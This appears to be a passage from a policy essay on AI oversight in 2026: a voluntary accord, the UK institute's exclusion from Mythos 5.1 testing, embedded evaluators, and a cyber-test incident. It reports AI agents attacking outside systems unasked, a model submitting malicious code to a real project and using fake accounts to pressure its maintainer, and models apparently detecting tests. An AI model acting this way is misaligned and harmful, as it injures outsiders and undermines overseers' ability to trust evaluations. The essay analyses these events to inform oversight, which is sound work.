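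A broader set of promises followed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Meta signed even though it had rejected the EU code. The accord is voluntary, unlike the AI Act.

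### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, but the UK institute had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute but had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and it raised fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist".

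The export controls may be part of the explanation. When they ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so it might well have been careful about showing a foreign government its least restricted model. But by September the controls had been gone for two months, and such caution would not explain why the institute had been able to test earlier models.

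Anthropic's June promise concerned American partners, so the company didn't break it. The omission also didn't end Anthropic's relationship with the institute. In December the company still told Parliament that it greatly valued their work together, and the institute continued its research on newer Claude models.

The institute's exclusion shows how little its relationship with Anthropic guarantees. The institute was probably the most successful outside attacker of Anthropic's filters, judging by its quick progress against those on Fable 5. A careful developer should want such a tester, but being in a hurry would give a developer a reason to prefer a less effective one. There is no evidence that Anthropic left the institute out for this reason, but because access is voluntary, an outsider would have a hard time knowing if it had.

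The institute can still attack the public version of a model after its release, but by then criminals can too. The institute may also lack the helpful-only models and internal policies that made its work on OpenAI's biology monitor so productive.

### Evaluators inside the company

Government institutes usually see a model shortly before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outsiders continuing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

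Part of the reason was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September.

Inside access would help uncover some failures that red-teaming can't easily reveal, such as the incorrect setting that left traffic from Anthropic's contractors unfiltered. A red team attacking the public product would never have encountered this fault, but an evaluator who could read the settings and logs might have noticed it.

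By October, Anthropic had given this kind of access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, as it reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). In November, OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

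| Developer | Evaluator | Main task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Red-team models and test alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
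| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | Access to one training run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Most of this work examines what a model might do against its developer's wishes, not whether a filter blocks a user's request for a weapon. Accenture's assignment comes closest to testing such filters. The new programs therefore supplement the work of bounty hunters, hired attackers and government institutes rather than replace it.

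OpenAI's version is also narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can examine a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list.

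OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but the dispute had intensified by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". An evaluator who sees only that part could find a problem there but could hardly rule out problems elsewhere.

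Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and thought the four groups were good choices, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, which is an easier standard to meet.

### Who pays them

In its October update, Anthropic set out what it wants from an evaluator, including no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Its largest partnership, with Accenture, is hard to reconcile with that. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and admits that a shared fund or government money would be better.

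The people who run Accenture's AI evaluation business may want to keep this client, even though the company is large enough to survive losing it. Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional rules and can face penalties if they overlook a fraud. As Anthropic acknowledges, AI evaluators don't yet have standards even for what they should see or how they should report it.

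Transluce accepts computing, equipment and office space from OpenAI, but no payment. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with other income can risk annoying a developer, but it still needs the developer to grant it access.

Outside testers can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

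The point about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic can end METR's access after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR could tell the public if that happened, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has emphasized the arrangement so much. The risk of embarrassment is a deterrent, but a weak one if billions of dollars depend on a release.

Giving outside testers access also creates a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Evaluators will become more attractive targets as they learn more about how developers build and protect their models.

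### What they may publish

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

In its report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. A House of Commons committee asked the company about the redactions in the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The company refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that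 this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The refusal is understandable, since the details might speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the public and parliamentary committees then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, including on whether the redactions were justified.

OpenAI's evaluators face similar restrictions and some additional ones. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the group may publicly describe the limits it worked under. If it did, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, though perhaps not what.

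Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because seeing unreleased models is one of the main reasons to be inside the company. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can decide whether to act on them.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on advanced AI. A law could settle who can dismiss an evaluator, which a contract with the developer is unlikely to do.

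### A test that reached a real software project

Both the EU code and the voluntary arrangements encourage developers to give testers models with few safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran such a test, which affected people who were not involved in it.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

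*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often, which suggests that it had not simply mistaken the real project for part of the exercise. When the institute asked the model about such an attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. The model's stated view of an action was therefore a poor guide to whether it would take that action in the middle of a task.

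Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often included remarks that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the test, and that part might not carry over to real work.

Switching the safeguards off made sense for measuring what the model could do, but it also removed filters that might have stopped the attack, and the live internet connection let the attack reach a stranger. Testers can leave the filters off and still protect outsiders by running the model on an isolated copy of the internet or by having a person approve anything it sends out. Either precaution makes the test slower or less realistic, and a less realistic test is easier for a model to detect.

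Anthropic later found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's own evaluations and internal use. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders from Anthropic's own tests, but a government institute or hired firm that receives a model without safeguards has to set up its own isolation.
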